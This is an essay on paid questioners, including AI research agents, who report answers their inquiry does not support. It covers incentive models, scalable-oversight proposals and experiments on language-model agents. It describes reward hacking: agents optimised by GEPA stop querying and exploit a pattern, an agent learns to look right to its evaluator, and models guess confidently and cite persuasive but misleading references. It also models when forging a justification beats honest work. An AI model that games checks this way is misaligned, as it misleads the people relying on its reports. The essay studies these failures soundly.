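# Can a demand for justification stop a paid questioner from reporting unsupported answers?

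## The questioner, her sources and the person who pays her

People often pay someone else to find things out. This questioner consults experts, reads documents or, increasingly, puts questions to AI models, and then gives a final answer to someone who did not watch her work. If her fee is the same whatever she answers, it gives her no reason to do the asking well, or at all. A common remedy is to demand a justification along with the answer, such as quotations from the people she consulted, the steps of her reasoning, a proof, or a test that anyone can run. How well this works depends on how hard it is to produce a passable justification without doing the inquiry.

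The *questioner* puts questions to her *sources*, which need not be people, and then reports a final answer to the *evaluator*. The evaluator decides the questioner's reward without having seen the whole inquiry.

A client with no medical training has to decide whether to pay for a new treatment, so he hires a contractor to find out whether it is safe. She questions a cardiologist, a liver specialist and a pharmacologist who worked on the trials, then reports yes or no. She is the questioner, the specialists are her sources, and the client is the evaluator. He pays her $3,000 when the report arrives. He can read her answer, but he cannot judge the medicine and was not on her calls with the specialists. Even if the specialists are honest, she could report an answer that what they told her does not support.

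### Moral hazard

Economists speak of *moral hazard* when someone's effort is hidden and her reward does not depend on it. The contractor's case is a nearly pure example. Three long interviews take her a week, one short call takes twenty minutes, and inventing the answer takes no time, but she is paid $3,000 in each case. Even if she is not dishonest, she may skip the third interview or stop asking once the cardiologist sounds relaxed.

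*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns the economist Bengt Holmström's model of moral hazard in teams into a text game for AI agents. In Holmström's model, work that is worth doing for the group may not be worth doing for the person who does it, because she bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. If her effort costs κ and raises the group's output by ΔY, the group gains when ΔY > κ, but she loses when αΔY < κ, where α is her share of the output. A flat fee is the limiting case in which α is zero, so any costly effort leaves her worse off.

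In the game, an agent can keep a local reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and a further *k* to find out which option in another agent's case is unsafe. In one version, the partners are scripted so that the team succeeds if and only if the agent queries. Querying is then profitable only when the agent's share of the team reward exceeds 0.35 + *k*, which is 45% when *k* is 0.10. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when doing so was slightly unprofitable and always queried when it was slightly profitable. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did almost the same, querying in 0 of 405 decisions when it was unprofitable and 404 of 405 when it was profitable.

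Two Anthropic models were less driven by reward. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying reduced its reward, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both could identify the higher-reward action without error. In their written reasons, they sometimes put the other agent's safety first. The moral hazard prediction therefore applies to agents that pursue their immediate payoff, and current models differ in how far they do so. The game also differs somewhat from the contractor's situation, because the query helps somebody else's decision, whereas her interviews would support her own report.

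### Unsupported is not the same as false

An *unsupported answer* is a final answer that the questioner's own findings do not justify, whether or not it is true. If the contractor calls nobody and writes "yes", her answer is unsupported even if the treatment is in fact safe. Suppose instead that she questions all three specialists carefully, they all point her to good trials, and she writes "yes". If a rare side effect turns up two years later, her answer was false, but her findings supported it. An answer can also be unsupported after hard work. If she does every interview, hears serious doubts from the liver specialist and writes "yes" anyway, her answer is as unsupported as the guess.

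The client should mind a lucky guess mostly because he cannot tell it from an unlucky one. If nine in ten of the treatments that clients ask about are safe, a contractor who always writes "yes" without phoning anyone will be right nine times in ten. Her record will look excellent even though she misses every unsafe treatment, and those are the ones he hired her to catch.

Something similar happened in Malenfant's game. GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise a score, increased the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while the model's query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents had stopped asking because the new instructions relied on the unsafe option having the highest visible value. When Malenfant changed that pattern but not the instructions, success fell to 12.5% and then to zero. The agents had found out nothing about the case in front of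 them, although the pattern was arguably evidence, and would have been decent evidence if it had stayed the same. Anyone who scored only the outcomes would have seen a perfect team until the pattern changed.

The specialists may disagree or may not know the answer. *Abstention* means reporting that the contractor found no supported answer, and a client who insists on a yes or a no rules this out before the contractor starts.

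### Three ways to pay her

Under flat pay, the contractor receives the same $3,000 from the client for either answer. She also does not care whether the treatment is safe, so the arrangement has the advantage of giving her no motive to shade the report in either direction. But she wants to avoid work, so she will tend to give whichever answer is easiest to write. Often that is the answer the client already expects, because it draws no follow-up questions.

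Paying her for one particular answer has a different effect. Suppose the manufacturer quietly offers her $3,000 for a "yes" and nothing for a "no". She now has good reason to work, but only towards a "yes", so she calls the most optimistic specialist and avoids the most pessimistic one. Milder versions are common. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, an economic analysis of paid advice, point out that firms commonly pay recruiters a fraction of a hired worker's salary, and only if the firm does hire. A recruiter on those terms earns nothing by advising against a candidate. The firm can accept this because it screens the candidate itself at the end, but the client has no such screening of his own.

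One-sided searching can be hard to spot even when all the evidence in a report is genuine. *Brave New Data* (2026) presents an economic model in which an agent privately chooses which of two possible answers to seek evidence for and how hard to look. She cannot fabricate evidence but may withhold what she finds. An evaluator therefore learns something from genuine evidence that the treatment is safe. If the agent reports nothing, however, the evaluator cannot tell whether she looked and found nothing, looked for evidence of the wrong answer, or did not look at all.

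Another scheme pays for convincing the evaluator. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, imagine hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. They expect lazy and incorrect answers. The physicist does have a reason to work under this scheme, but the work goes into making the answers look good. AI training can have the same problem. They cite an agent in a 3D simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human evaluator.

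The questioner here receives flat pay, but a demand for justification pushes her towards being paid to convince. Once the client pays only for answers whose justification passes his check, her pay depends on passing it. This solves the problem of idleness only if she cannot pass without a real inquiry; otherwise, the client may just be paying for better-written guesses. Most experimental studies reward an adviser or a debater for winning someone over, so their results do not automatically apply to a questioner who started out indifferent.

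### Where the role occurs in AI

The clearest case is the research agent, an AI system that takes a question, runs searches, opens documents and writes up an answer. The user reads the write-up but seldom the documents. The agent is trained with a reward signal instead of being paid a fee, and that signal can fail in the same way as the contractor's fee. Malenfant observes that AI agents in general use tokens, time and computing power to check a claim. If training gave every tidy report the same reward and penalised each search, it would favour tidy reports based on the fewest searches.

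In some experiments on *scalable oversight*, the study of methods for reliably supervising AI systems even when they surpass their supervisors at the task, the questioner is a human. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had non-experts chat with an unreliable AI model and then answer hard multiple-choice questions. Some were exam questions in specialist subjects; others concerned a story of about 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to consult. The researchers told participants to extract answers in which they could be justifiably confident. Participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

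That result is encouraging about what a willing questioner can do with an unreliable source, though only five people worked on each task. It doesn't show whether a paid questioner would be willing, because the research design assumes that the non-experts are "well aligned", meaning that they are trying to get the answer right. The researchers left payment to the contracting firm Surge AI. They also had an answer key to score against, which the client in the medical example lacks.

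*Iterated amplification* builds the questioner's role into the AI's training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a human receives a question too hard to answer directly and picks out useful subquestions. Copies of the current AI model answer those, and the human decides on a final answer. The model then learns to predict the answers that the human and the copies produce together, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Because there is no outside measure of a good answer, the standard depends entirely on how the human splits the question and combines the results. A human who did this carelessly would teach the model to be careless. The paper's experiments could not show this happening, because they used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human on five toy problems.

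*HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised relative of amplification. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which Paul Christiano first published in 2016, defines it through a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answers Hugh would give if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on down a tree. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes gives the example of choosing a holiday, in which one copy looks up flight prices, another climates and a third travel restrictions.

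Everyone in such a tree except those at the bottom questions the people below and is a source for the person above, so an unsupported answer can move up the tree. In the comments under paulfchristiano's post, Vaniver describes a Hugh who wants to prove a conjecture and asks three copies to prove three lemmas for him. If one copy replies "proved" without a proof, the Hugh above may build on it in good faith, and his own report will accurately describe what he heard. Vaniver also allows a copy to reply that it did not know how to make progress.

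Christiano guesses in the same thread that a tree with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day's thought each could perhaps get from no calculus to general relativity. That tree holds more than a billion copies, so if one in a million shirked, it would still contain over a thousand unsupported answers. Some of these would affect the answer at the top, though many would not.

Whether anyone in the tree has a motive to shirk depends on the tree's design. Barnes describes HCH as made entirely of humans who are trying to give a good answer, which assumes that no one has such a motive. But Christiano's post also defines a variant in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm fills each position and maximises a human's evaluation of its output, so every level is rewarded for convincing the evaluator.

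In *debate*, opponents do much of the questioner's work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. A commenter on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that amplification needs a human who can find the right subquestions, while debate needs only a human who can check a breakdown that the debaters have found.

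### Neighbouring statements of the problem

No founding text seems to cover the exact combination of a hidden inquiry, flat pay and an evaluator who sees only the answer and its justification. The nearest thing in the AI literature is probably Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, adapted from a 2019 talk. It considers how someone deciding on laser eye surgery could get good advice from experts who care only about their score, when she can't easily check the outcome or their full reasoning. Ought proposes judging hard answers by asking easier subquestions, and splitting those until a person can settle each one directly. This case is much like the contractor's, but Ought studies the experts' incentives. The experts earn more when the judge prefers their answer, so they are not on flat pay, and the talk does not cover what would keep the judges diligent as they ask the subquestions.

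AI researchers tend to distrust the source and trust the person asking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* at least makes that trust an explicit assumption, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

Economists, by contrast, have distrusted the hired inquirer for decades. Whitmeyer and Zhang trace work on "delegated expertise" to Lambert in 1986, Demski and Sappington in 1987 and Osband in 1989. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) describes models of this kind, in which the agent secretly chooses what to learn and what to report, based on expected payment minus the cost of learning. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a principal can get such an agent to gather whatever information the principal wants and report it honestly, provided that the truth eventually comes out and the contract can depend on it. They call the situation "hopeless"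 if the principal's only information about the truth is what the agent says, because the principal then cannot pay an agent who learned and reported honestly differently from one who did neither.

The client has little recourse, but he can still ask to see more than the word "yes". Whitmeyer and Zhang study findings that an agent cannot credibly show to anyone, while *Brave New Data* studies evidence that an agent can show but cannot fake. The contractor's interview notes fall somewhere between the two, because she can show them to the client but can also make them up.

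## What the reward and the check must be for honest inquiry to pay

Let *w* be the contractor's fee and *c* the cost to her of doing the inquiry, including the other work she gives up. If the fee is flat, she keeps *w* − *c* if she interviews the specialists and *w* if she guesses, so she guesses. A bigger fee doesn't change her choice, since it adds the same amount to both. Because "yes" and "no" pay equally well, even a slight private preference, such as liking the cardiologist who worked on the trials, determines which one she writes.

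The client therefore has to base her pay on the justification, because it is the only thing that he can inspect and that an inquiry would change.

### Her four options

A small model helps work out what the client needs. It illustrates the contractor's case but is not a published result, and it leaves out a lot.

The client pays the questioner *w* for either answer if he accepts its justification, and a smaller amount, *u*, if she abstains. If he rejects the justification, she loses *L*. With probability *s*, the interviews give her enough to support an answer. She can also write a *forged justification*, one made to pass the check even though her inquiry did not establish the answer. She is risk-neutral, so she cares only about what she earns on average.

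In the example, one unit is $30, which makes her $3,000 fee equal to 100.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Fee for an answer whose justification the client accepts | 100 |
| *u* | Pay for abstaining | 40 |
| *g* | *w* − *u*, the premium for an accepted answer over abstaining | 60 |
| *c* | Cost of the inquiry | 20 |
| *s* | Probability that the inquiry finds support | 0.6 |
| *f* | Cost of forging a justification | 5 |
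| *d* | Probability that the client rejects a forged justification | varies |
| *e* | Probability that he rejects an honest one | 0 at first |
| *L* | Her loss if he rejects it | 100, the whole fee |

She has four sensible options, with these average payoffs:

- Abstain at once, without calling anyone: *u*
- Forge at once: *w* − *f* − *dL*
- Inquire, report support if she finds it, and forge if she doesn't: *s*(*w* − *eL*) + (1 − *s*)(*w* − *f* − *dL*) − *c*
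- Inquire, report support if she finds it, and abstain if she doesn't: *s*(*w* − *eL*) + (1 − *s*)*u* − *c*

The client wants her to choose the last option. Suppose she has made her calls and found nothing. She has already spent *c*, so it no longer affects her choice. She gets *u* if she abstains and *w* − *f* − *dL* if she forges. She therefore abstains if *g* ≤ *f* + *dL*.

Now go back to the morning before the first call. She could abstain at once and collect *u*. Honest inquiry beats that if *s*(*w* − *eL*) + (1 − *s*)*u* − *c* ≥ *u*. Subtracting *u* from both sides leaves *s*(*g* − *eL*) ≥ *c*, or *g* ≥ *c*/*s* + *eL*. Forging at once needs no condition of its own. If forging pays no more than abstaining, and abstaining pays no more than honest inquiry, then forging cannot pay more than honest inquiry either. So she inquires and reports honestly when

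*c*/*s* + *eL* ≤ *g* ≤ *f* + *dL*.

The left-hand side is her average cost of earning the premium honestly. If six inquiries in ten find support, she needs an average of 1/0.6 inquiries for each supported answer, at a cost of *c*/*s*. She also bears an expected loss of *eL* from the client wrongly rejecting good work. The right-hand side is her average cost of earning the premium by forgery, which is the cost of writing the forgery plus the chance of rejection times the loss. The premium must cover the cost of earning it honestly but not the cost of earning it by forgery.

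Hard questions raise the left-hand side. If she finds support through the interviews only three times in ten, *c*/*s* doubles from 33 to 67, and a premium of 60 no longer covers it. She then abstains without calling anyone if the client's check is good, and forges if it is poor.

### How good the check has to be

With the example's numbers and a client who never rejects an honest justification, the left-hand side is 33.3, well below the premium of 60. The right-hand side is 5 + 100*d*, which reaches 60 when *d* is 0.55. If the client catches fewer than 55% of forgeries, the questioner will forge in at least some cases.

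However, inquiring first and forging only if she finds nothing beats forging at once when *f* + (*d* − *e*)*L* ≥ *c*/*s*, which here means *d* is at least about 0.28. The table gives her average payoff at one value of *d* in each range.

| | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.4 | *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain at once | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Forge at once | **75** | 55 | 25 |
| Inquire, forge if nothing turns up | 70 | **62** | 50 |
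| Inquire, abstain if nothing turns up | 56 | 56 | **56** |

The middle column may be the most awkward for the client. The contractor does phone the specialists, and her report is sound six times in ten. The other four times she forges, and the client misses 60% of those forgeries. About 29% of the answers he accepts are therefore unsupported, even though her phone records would show that she made her calls.

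He could improve his check until he catches 55% of forgeries, but it is cheaper to raise the pay for abstention from 40 to 60, which lowers the premium to 40. The condition holds at *d* = 0.4 for any premium between 33.3 and 45, so the premium was too high but the check was good enough. Honest inquiry now pays her 64, against 62 for inquiring and forging when she finds nothing, 60 for abstaining at once and 55 for forging at once.

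Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that strong rewards for the easily measured part of a public official's job draw effort away from the other parts. He suggests that a postal service that cuts the cost of delivery without slowing it down will make more mistakes with the mail. For this reason, he expects governments to use weak financial incentives. Passing the check is the easily measured part of the contractor's job.

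The model probably makes the client's problem look easier than it is, because it treats a forgery written after three real interviews like one written from nothing. After the interviews, the contractor has real names, dates and remarks to build on, so her forgery should be easier to write and harder to catch. The right-hand side must be enough to deter this better-informed forgery, so the client should estimate *f* and *d* for a contractor who has already made her calls.

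### Strict checks and discriminating checks

Suppose the client wrongly rejects one honest justification in ten. The questioner then has less reason to do the work, and the left-hand side rises from 33.3 to 43.3. A premium can now satisfy the condition only if 5 + 100*d* is at least 43.3, so *d* must be at least about 0.38 instead of 0.28. At the original premium of 60, forging at once is her best option whenever *d* is below about 0.38.

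In general, a workable premium exists only if (*d* − *e*)*L* ≥ *c*/*s* − *f*. The client's strictness affects this condition only through *d* − *e*, the difference between how often he rejects forgeries and how often he rejects honest work. If he catches 30% of forgeries and never rejects honest work, a premium between 33.3 and 35 will keep her honest. If he then also rejects, at random, one in five of the reports he would have accepted, he catches 44% of forgeries but rejects 20% of honest reports. The premium would have to be at least 53.3 and at most 49, so no premium works.

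Demanding more paperwork can unintentionally make a check harder for an honest contractor to pass than for a forger. Suppose the client requires a signed quotation from every specialist. The honest contractor may fail because the liver specialist's hospital doesn't let him sign anything, an obstacle the forger never faces. Whether the rule helps depends on how much harder it is to fake a signature than to obtain one.

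The penalty *L* multiplies the difference *d* − *e*, so a heavy penalty can make up for a weak check, as long as the check discriminates at all. If *L* is 200, a difference of 0.14 is enough. If *d* equals *e*, no penalty helps, and the condition reduces to *c*/*s* ≤ *f*, which means she is honest only if finding a supported answer takes no more effort than forging one. A full mathematical proof may meet this condition, since it may be as hard to fake as to find, but three paragraphs of quotation are easier to fake.

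### Hidden effort in economics

The value of a discriminating check has a counterpart in the economic theory of hidden effort. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, studied an agent who receives a share of a payoff that both sides can see and that depends on his private effort and luck. Holmström found that basing the agent's pay on a further signal as well helps if and only if the signal provides information about his effort that the payoff doesn't. Even a very noisy signal can meet this condition and be valuable, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

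A check with *d* equal to *e* is uninformative in this sense, because a rejection is no evidence of forgery. Holmström's result is more favorable to weak checks than the contractor model is. His agent can work a little harder in response to a slightly better incentive, whereas the contractor either does her interviews or doesn't. A small difference between *d* and *e* will not persuade her to do them unless *L* is large.

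In Holmström's example, a repairman's care determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine can also stop because of a component he doesn't control. If his employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays him more when the failure was outside his control. The client could use similar information when a contractor reports finding no supported answer. If the client learns that the manufacturer never released the liver data, he has less reason to suspect the contractor.

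The client also doesn't have to check every report. Holmström points out that looking at a signal only at random saves money and still gives an incentive. If the signal is precise and the penalty is high enough, the chance of looking can be arbitrarily small. In the contractor's case, if the client phones the specialists about one report in ten, and always recognises a forgery when he does, *d* = 0.1. With a premium of 60, *L* must then be at least 550, more than five times her fee. To have that much at stake, she would have to post a deposit or stand to lose years of future work. In Holmström's model, the agent's wealth limits the penalty.

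He assumes a risk-averse agent because moral hazard is avoidable with a risk-neutral one, who can bear the whole result of his effort, good or bad. The contractor is risk-neutral, but the problem remains because the client has no result to pass on to her when payment is due. If she were risk-averse, she would want extra pay for the risk of a wrongful rejection, but she would also be less inclined to forge.

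The contractor's effort goes into learning something rather than making something. *Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987) studies this kind of problem. In *Hierarchical Regulatory Control*, from the same year, they consider a regulator who oversees a monopoly on behalf of consumers and must be motivated to acquire the expertise to do it. The best arrangement deliberately distorts what the monopoly does, partly to control the regulator. Getting someone to learn can therefore require distorting what others do, as well as paying her.

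An expert may also care about the decision itself. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who only partly agrees with the decision maker chooses what to learn about the ideal action for each of them. If he gets to decide, he learns what is best for himself and does it. If he can only advise, the decision maker discounts advice based on what is best for the expert. A contractor with a private preference could similarly search one-sidedly.

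### Paying for "I found nothing"

Clients tend to resent paying for an abstention. Suppose this client pays nothing for one, so that *u* is 0 and the premium is the full 100. Then *d* must be at least 0.95. Paying 40 for an abstention lowers that minimum to 0.55, and paying 60 lowers it to 0.35. If she is honest, his average bill is 60 + 0.4*u*, so it rises from 60 to 76 and then to 84. The higher bill lets him use a weaker check, which may well be worth it if checking is expensive.

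If the client raises *u* above 66.7, the premium drops below 33.3, and the contractor will skip the search and report that she found nothing. In *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter describe the same temptation for a fund manager who is paid a fraction of a benchmark plus a bonus for beating it. If the manager can't credibly communicate what he has learned, he may skimp on research and "feign a neutral signal". As a remedy, they describe an additional incentive to report extreme signals. The client could also ask for a record of the search before he pays for an abstention, so that an idle contractor would have to forge something to abstain as well as to answer.

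Tests of AI models commonly give no points for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. However unsure the model is, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise similar model that answers "I don't know".

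In the contractor model's terms, *f* and *u* are both 0, since a guess takes no effort to write and abstaining earns no points. Both *g* and *L* are one point. The right-hand condition becomes *d* ≥ 1, so the test-taker has a reason to abstain only if every guess is certain to fail.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

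Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of nine. Some national exams deduct marks for wrong answers on the same principle. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions because a model can then adapt to it. If the graders keep it secret, a cautious model will do well under one threshold and a bold one under another, and developers will argue about which is right. They also want the change made to the main benchmarks, since one more specialised test of hallucination would carry little weight against all the others.

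This scheme rewards a test-taker for correct answers, as marked by someone with an answer key. The client has no key and wants supported answers. The difference matters when one answer is usually right. At a threshold of 0.8, the penalty for a wrong answer is four points, so the contractor who always writes "yes" when nine in ten treatments are safe expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points per answer. The penalty discourages wild guesses, but she still gains by answering without doing any work. To make her abstain or do some work, the client would have to set the threshold above 0.9.

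Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the problem either. Kalai and colleagues observe that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. The contractor in the middle column of the table acts the same way, making her calls and then bluffing if they don't give her an answer.

### Answers that nobody can ever verify

The client in the model can sometimes tell forged justifications from honest ones, but for some questions there may be nothing to compare an answer with except other people's answers. For example, if a central bank raises interest rates, nobody will ever observe what would have happened if it had lowered them. *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* is about polls on questions like this, in which respondents earn rewards based on how their answers relate to everyone else's. It proves that if the poll's designer doesn't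 know what information the respondents started with, no reward scheme can guarantee that each of them does strictly better by reporting honestly.

It also offers a weaker goal, "helpful reporting", in which respondents move the published result of the poll towards what they believe is the true distribution of opinions, even if this means giving an answer that isn't their own first choice. A simple reward scheme makes this behaviour an equilibrium, so nobody gains by departing from it alone, and the published result converges to the true distribution of opinions. However, the client learns only what the respondents believe, so a hundred contractors who had phoned nobody could accurately report their shared prejudice about the treatment.

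Hired annotators present a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of AI outputs, and developers train the model on their choices. An annotator who clicks at random saves time and is hard to catch. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model annotators who choose both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They propose a payment framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and three properties that a good framework should have. One is "uninformed equilibrium incompatibility", which is meant to rule out cases like a client paying two contractors whenever they agree, where both can write "yes" without doing the work and still be paid. They hoped to prove that their framework has all three properties but had not yet done so.

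Paying for agreement thus replaces one hidden-effort problem with another, unless the scheme makes it harder for contractors to agree without looking. Requiring a justification can do that to some extent. Two idle contractors can easily agree on "yes", but they are much less likely to invent the same remark by the liver specialist, at least if they can't talk to each other.

### One investigator or two partisans

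In the contractor model, the client pays for justifications. Sometimes he can see the evidence but can't base pay on it, because no court could say whether it met the terms of the contract. He can then base pay only on the decision he makes. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that in this case he may do better to hire two people to look for evidence on opposite sides than one person to look at both.

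Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model in *Sequential Advocacy*. A decision maker can move in one direction, move in the other or keep the status quo. Evidence on only one side justifies a move towards that side. Evidence on both sides cancels out, so he keeps the status quo, as he would with no evidence. An investigator who looks into both sides and finds an excellent argument for each therefore earns the same as one who finds nothing.

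In their set-up, the client pays a single investigator only if he moves away from the status quo, which makes it expensive to get her to look into both sides. Let *x* be the probability that looking into one side turns up evidence. If she looks into one side, she is paid with probability *x*. If she looks into both, she is paid with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), because exactly one search must succeed. With *x* = 0.4, the second search raises her chance of being paid only from 0.40 to 0.48. If each search costs her 20, the reward has to be 250 to make the second one worthwhile, and the client then pays 120 on average for work that costs her 40. When *x* is 0.5 or more, the second search doesn't improve her chances, so no reward will induce it.

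Suppose the client instead hires two partisans and pays each only if the decision goes that partisan's way. Each wins with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if he searches, and never wins if he doesn't. A reward of about 83 therefore covers each partisan's search cost of 20, and the client pays 40 on average for both, a third of the earlier price for the same evidence.

The client might also reward the status quo, but that again leads to overpaid abstention. Beniers and colleagues examine a version in which both partisans search over two periods. If one finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, so he will keep searching only if he is paid for that outcome. But the status quo also results when neither finds anything, so he may be paid for doing nothing, and the client has to offer more to make him work. They suggest letting one partisan search first and setting the other's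 reward after seeing what the first has found. This reduces the overpayment, though the decision takes longer or rests on less information.

Tirole had earlier applied the idea to the legal system and to government, where a spending ministry argues for its own cause and the finance ministry worries about the deficit. In both cases, everyone knows that each side is supposed to be one-sided.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the contractor. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, as Beniers and colleagues present it, agents can't forge or conceal evidence, but forgery is the client's main worry. The client can also base the contractor's pay on a justification, so he isn't limited to rewarding decisions. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that depend on the information an agent provides, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones. That gives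 the client some reason to consider paying someone to challenge the contractor's report, but the challenger's incentives need a check too.

### Do AI agents respond to the price of asking?

The calculations above assume a questioner who compares payoffs and picks the best. Malenfant tested a similar assumption in the July 2026 experiments on language models, which measured whether a model pays for information when, and only when, its own reward makes that worthwhile. Unlike the questioner, the models had no justification to forge, and the game rewarded them for a local task and for the team's success.

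An agent that gives up its local task to query can post a warning about the unsafe option on a public board before both agents make their final choices. In the standard version, team success is worth 0.50, a correct final choice 0.15, and the local task 0.35. The query cost *k* is 0.10.

In the version with scripted partners, Malenfant varied the query cost and the agent's share of the team reward, over 3,015 decisions per model. For each of nine query costs, theory predicts the share at which the agent should switch from its local task to querying. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol switched within 0.013 of the predicted share, Nemotron-3 Ultra within 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8 within 0.030. All three come fairly close to the questioner in the formal model, who compares payoffs, although Opus also queried in many cases where doing so lowered its payoff.

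At the exact point of indifference, where the reward favours neither action, Sol queried in 68.9% of decisions, Opus in all of them and Nemotron in 11 of 405. Flat pay puts the contractor in a similar position, because she earns the same whatever she answers and something other than money decides what she reports. The models evidently break ties differently, and a client who paid them equally for every answer would be relying on those tie-breakers without knowing what they were.

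A model that breaks ties well in one setting may not do so in another. In the scripted test, Fable 5 almost always queried, even when this lowered its own payoff. In the full game, where its partner was another agent making its own choices, it queried in only 55.6% of cases when queries were free, in 5.6% when they cost 0.15 and never when they cost 0.40. Sol kept querying at higher costs. Once *k* is above 0.15, an agent whose partner queries anyway earns more by sticking to its local task, yet Sol still queried in 70% of cases at a cost of 0.30. At 0.40, it queried in only 4.4%. Each figure comes from three batches of 15 games, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, anyone relying on a model's good character instead of its incentives would want to test that character in the setting where the model will work.

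Malenfant also tried changing what the optimisation rewards. When GEPA rewrote Opus's instructions to raise the game's score, it produced three versions, all with 100% team success. One made the model query every time, and the team still succeeded every time after Malenfant changed the pattern of unsafe options. With the other two, the model hardly queried, and team success collapsed after the change, as it had with Muse Spark's instructions.

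His alternative, CREDIT, builds sets of "twins", games that look identical to the agent but have different unsafe options, so no fixed rule about appearances can succeed in all of them. CREDIT then replays each game with and without the query. It gives credit for querying only if, in every twin, the agent queries and the query beats the best alternative after its costs. Five models given CREDIT's instructions kept querying when the pattern changed. Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus queried and then chose safely essentially every time, but the smaller open-weight models often failed to use the warnings they received.

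In the contractor model, twins raise *d* for a guesser without raising *e* for someone who looks. The client can't build twins of a medical trial because he doesn't control the facts. But he could mix in a few treatments whose safety record he already knows, including some that look safe and aren't, and dock the contractor's pay if she reports the expected "yes" for those. This works only while she can't tell the planted questions from the real ones.

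## Justifications that pass without supporting the answer

Quotations, written reasoning, tests and formal proofs can all pass the client's check without supporting the answer. They differ in how hard they are to forge and in what remains unverified after they pass.

### Quotations and citations

The client wants to know whether the liver specialist said what the contractor quotes, whether the quotation supports a "yes", and whether it fairly reflects what she heard. He can settle the first question with a phone call and may settle the second by reading carefully, but the quotation doesn't show what she left out. Suppose the specialist said that he saw no liver damage in the first month, then added that this kind of damage takes three months to appear. The contractor can quote the first half word for word and omit the second.

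Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, built an early AI questioner that had to cite its sources. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model chose its own searches, opened links, saved passages as references, and wrote an answer from them. Human labellers compared pairs of answers along with their references, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, labellers preferred its answers to those written by humans using the same browser.

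WebGPT's answers included references because labellers find it much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true. But Nakano and colleagues warn that judging answers this way rewards a model for picking references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. When they asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They also worried that citations made its answers look more authoritative and that users would therefore rely on them too much.

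A few months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made it impossible for a model to invent a quotation. Their GopherCite model read web pages that Google returned and wrote an answer followed by a quotation, and the software let it quote only words that appeared on the page. Without that constraint, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after its initial fine-tuning. Raters then judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. GopherCite met both standards on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. When it declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90% and 80%, which supports rewarding models for abstaining when they are unsure.

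A genuine, relevant quotation can still come from an unreliable page, and GopherCite treated every page its search returned as reliable. Menick and colleagues also do not claim that the quotation is the reason for the answer. The model writes the answer before the quotation, although the page is in its context throughout. A contractor who settles on "yes" and then searches her notes for a remark that fits will usually find one if her notes are long enough.

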